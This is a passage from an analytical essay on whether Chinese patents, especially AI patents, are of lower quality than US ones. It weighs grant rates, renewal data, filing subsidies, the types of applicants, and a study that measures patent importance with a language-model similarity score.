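Domestic applicants now file about twice as many applications as they did three years ago. If CNIPA granted exactly half of each group's applications three years after filing, this year's domestic grants would equal only 24 percent of this year's domestic applications. The same calculation gives 45 percent for foreign applicants. Delay alone could therefore produce about half of the gap between 26 and 68 percent. Boeing and colleagues followed applications from filing to outcome and found grant rates of 40 to 60 percent in most fields and years.

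The crude ratio of grants to applications has since risen a great deal. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Indicators 2025* (2025) counts 1.83 million applications to CNIPA in 2024, of which 91.5 percent were domestic. CNIPA granted 1.04 million patents that year, about 938,000 of them to domestic applicants. Grants therefore equalled 56 percent of applications for domestic applicants and 69 percent for foreign ones. Some of the increase in the domestic ratio must come from slower growth in filings rather than better inventions.

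WIPO also reports the outcomes of applications that CNIPA finished processing in 2024, which largely avoids the problem of delay. CNIPA rejected 29.6 percent, the highest share among the ten large offices WIPO compares, and applicants withdrew or abandoned another 136,500 applications. About 62 percent became patents, compared with 75.5 percent in Japan. WIPO warns against treating these shares as grant rates and notes that a rejection may not be final.

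How China's grant rate compares with that of the United States depends heavily on how the rate is defined. Thomas and Murdick put the US rate at just over 50 percent, which makes China's 45 percent look normal. But the *IP5 Statistics Report 2019*, published jointly by the world's five largest patent offices, puts the USPTO's rate at 77.3 percent for 2019.

For AI, the evidence is mainly counts. Fang and colleagues found that CNIPA has granted more AI patents a year than the USPTO since 2020. AI patents rose from 3 percent of all CNIPA's grants in 2014 to 20.5 percent in 2023, about the same share as in the United States. So a great many of the applications that worried Thomas and Murdick passed examination, though the counts don't include those that failed. The patent research company GreyB, in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Patent Landscape*, puts the Chinese grant ratio for AI at about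 32 percent in 2023. If GreyB divided one year's grants by the same year's applications, its figure would be well below the real success rate because AI filings were growing rapidly.

It is also unclear how reliably a Chinese grant indicates a patent's quality. Fang and colleagues cite research that found the two offices' examination standards broadly comparable, but Boeing and colleagues cite other work suggesting that heavy workloads and low salaries may weaken Chinese examination.

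### Renewal as a test of value

Renewal reflects the owner's opinion of a patent rather than the examiner's. A patent lapses if its owner stops paying the renewal fees, and a sensible owner pays only while the protection seems worth more than the fee. An owner who drops a patent soon after grant probably expects little from it.

Renewal has to be compared between patents of the same age. If owners in two countries give up 10 percent of their remaining patents each year, 81 percent are still in force after two years, but only 35 percent after ten. A country whose patents were all two years old would therefore seem to have far better patents than one whose patents were all ten years old, even though owners in both renewed at the same rate. China's AI patents are much younger than American ones, so a simple count of those still in force makes China look better than a same-age comparison would.

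Differences in fee schedules make US patents appear more durable than Chinese ones, even when patents of the same age are compared. The USPTO collects fees 3.5, 7.5 and 11.5 years after grant, while CNIPA collects one every year. Two years after grant, the owner of a Chinese patent has already had to decide whether to keep paying, but the owner of a US patent has not yet faced a fee. After paying the last fee, US patent owners keep the patent for the rest of its term at no further cost, while Chinese patent owners must still decide every year whether to renew.

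The best published figures cover all technologies. According to the IP5 Offices' *IP5 Statistics Report 2024 Edition* (2025), 44 percent of patents granted by the USPTO last the full 20 years from filing, compared with 26 percent at CNIPA. The gap is narrower at the midpoint, with more than half of US patents lasting at least 16 years and more than half of Chinese ones at least 14. China's 20-year figure is close to Japan's 28 percent and well above South Korea's 16 percent. The United States is the exception, probably in part because of its fee schedule. If examination takes about two years, the last US fee is due about 14 years after filing, which is when the Chinese and US figures begin to diverge widely.

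These figures are also grouped by patent office, not by the owner's nationality. A patent that reached its twentieth year in 2024 dates from about 2004. According to data from Boeing and colleagues, overseas applicants filed 62 percent of the applications for Chinese invention patents from 2000 to 2004 (299,000 of 482,000). The 26 percent survival rate therefore reflects how long foreign companies kept their Chinese patents more than it reflects the quality of Chinese inventions.

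More recent renewal behavior can only be inferred from the number of patents in force. China had 4.21 million at the end of 2022 and 4.99 million a year later, an increase of about 778,000. CNIPA granted 921,000 patents in 2023, so about 142,000 must have lapsed or expired, equal to 3.4 percent of the initial stock. The same calculation gives 6.9 percent for China in 2024 and 6.1 percent for the United States in 2023. These rates are a poor basis for a conclusion, because China's doubled in a year and the totals again include every technology. The 2024 figure might still be a sign of weak Chinese patents, since a young stock should lose fewer patents than an old one.

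According to GreyB, 87 percent of Chinese and 88 percent of US AI patents from 2019 to 2024 are active. These nearly equal shares give little support to GreyB's view that China's inactive patents are a sign of difficulty in maintaining such a large portfolio. Most of the patents are also too recent to show whether their owners will keep renewing them. A US patent granted after mid-2021 had not reached its first renewal fee by the end of 2024. Boeing and colleagues found that, in China, owners who stop paying renewal fees do so about ten years after filing on average, so applications from 2017 will not reach that point until 2027.

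Across all technologies, owners keep US patents longer than Chinese ones, but the figures for AI patents are inconclusive.

### Subsidies and other reasons to file

For many years, Chinese governments at various levels paid people to file patents. Thomas and Murdick connect these subsidies, along with tax breaks, to "Made in China 2025", a national plan to move industry into higher-value products. Critics quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China and US battle, quietly but fiercely, on yet another tech front* say that a subsidy could exceed the cost of filing, so an applicant could profit from a worthless invention and collect several subsidies by splitting one invention into several applications.

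Some incentives to patent were not financial. China IPR notes that patent targets appeared in government plans and in the evaluation of institutions, and that patents could count toward a graduate degree. Boeing and colleagues cite studies that found that tax cuts and national targets distorted patenting, including one by Sun and colleagues (2021) on a rush of patenting at the end of the year, when officials with annual targets have reason to seek more patents.

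Since 2021 CNIPA has been trying to end the subsidies and weed out "irregular" applications, those that do not reflect genuine inventive work. These made up roughly 10 percent of all filings in 2025, according to China IP Law Update's *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (2026). Grants of invention patents fell by 7 percent that year, and grants of utility models by 27 percent. CNIPA gave no reason for the decline, but China IP Law Update suggests that the crackdown and stricter examination of utility models caused it.

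Applications for invention patents rose as subsidies were withdrawn, which suggests that subsidies were not the main reason to file. CNIPA received 1.4 million of these applications in 2019 and 1.83 million in 2024. China IP Law Update's *China 2025 Patent Filing Trends* reports a further rise of 5.4 percent in 2025, while utility model applications fell by almost 17 percent. This suggests that policy pressure had more effect on utility models, which are cheaper, but few AI patents are of this type. Promotions, tax breaks and targets can also survive the end of a cash subsidy, so continued growth does not prove that applicants now file only for commercial reasons.

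### Universities and state-owned companies

These incentives matter more for AI in China than they would in the United States because the applicants are different. Fang and colleagues list the ten largest patent owners in each branch of AI. Large multinational companies lead every branch in the United States. In China, Tencent and Baidu usually rank near the top, but Tsinghua University, Zhejiang University, several other universities and the state-owned State Grid also appear repeatedly.

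A private company normally wants a patent to protect something it sells or to gain leverage over competitors. A state-owned company may instead want one to meet an administrative target, and universities may want them for rankings and promotions. Patents sought for these reasons can still cover good inventions, and private Chinese companies do cite patents from both groups. But if a patent was obtained for a promotion, the university has little reason to keep paying for it once the promotion comes through. Renewal rates by type of owner would therefore be especially informative.

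The state sector does not account for most of the boom, however. Boeing and colleagues matched patent applicants to China's business registry and found that private Chinese companies' share of applications rose from a marginal level in 2000 to between 40 and 60 percent in every broad field of technology by 2019.

### Whether Chinese patents have become more important

Boeing and colleagues, two of whom work at the University of Toronto, also provide the main evidence that Chinese patents have improved. They used a large language model to turn the abstract of each application into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Comparing two lists gives a similarity score between −1 and 1. They then calculated

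log importance = average similarity to applications from the next three years − average similarity to applications from the previous three years

using only applications in the same broad field. An application that resembles later ones more than earlier ones gets a high score, because it seems both new and influential. If its average similarity is 0.50 to earlier applications and 0.53 to later ones, it scores 0.03. One that merely repeats familiar ideas in a field that stays the same scores about zero.

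Unlike citations, this measure of importance does not depend on national citing rules. It agrees reasonably well with other signs of quality. Among applications from 2010, those that scored one standard deviation higher had a grant rate 4.9 percentage points higher. High-scoring patents also tended to receive more citations.

Average importance peaked in 2002, fell until 2010 and then rose again until 2015. In the study's breakdown by applicant, overseas applicants account for nearly half of the fall and private Chinese companies for only about an eighth, which suggests a cause other than subsidies. Private Chinese companies then contributed over 40 percent of the recovery, more than any other group.

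This is good evidence against the view that the quality of Chinese patents declined steadily as their number grew. It is weaker evidence about AI patents, because the scores cover all technologies and stop in 2015, before most Chinese AI patents existed. The scores also include applications that CNIPA later rejected. They compare Chinese patents only with one another over time, so they cannot show whether the average Chinese patent has caught up with the average American one.

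Using similarity to later applications as a sign of influence has a further problem. If a subsidy or a fashion leads thousands of companies to file near-copies of the same idea, the early applications will score highly even if none of the later applicants learned anything from them. AI seems particularly exposed to this because its filings surge suddenly. The measure also ranks overseas applicants' patents below those of Chinese companies, universities and institutes from as early as 2000, although foreign companies presumably filed only their better inventions in China. Boeing and colleagues find the extent of the overseas decline hard to reconcile with the growing importance of the Chinese market. Chinese inventors may really have stopped needing foreign ideas that early, but patents may also score highly because they resemble whatever Chinese applicants happened to file next.
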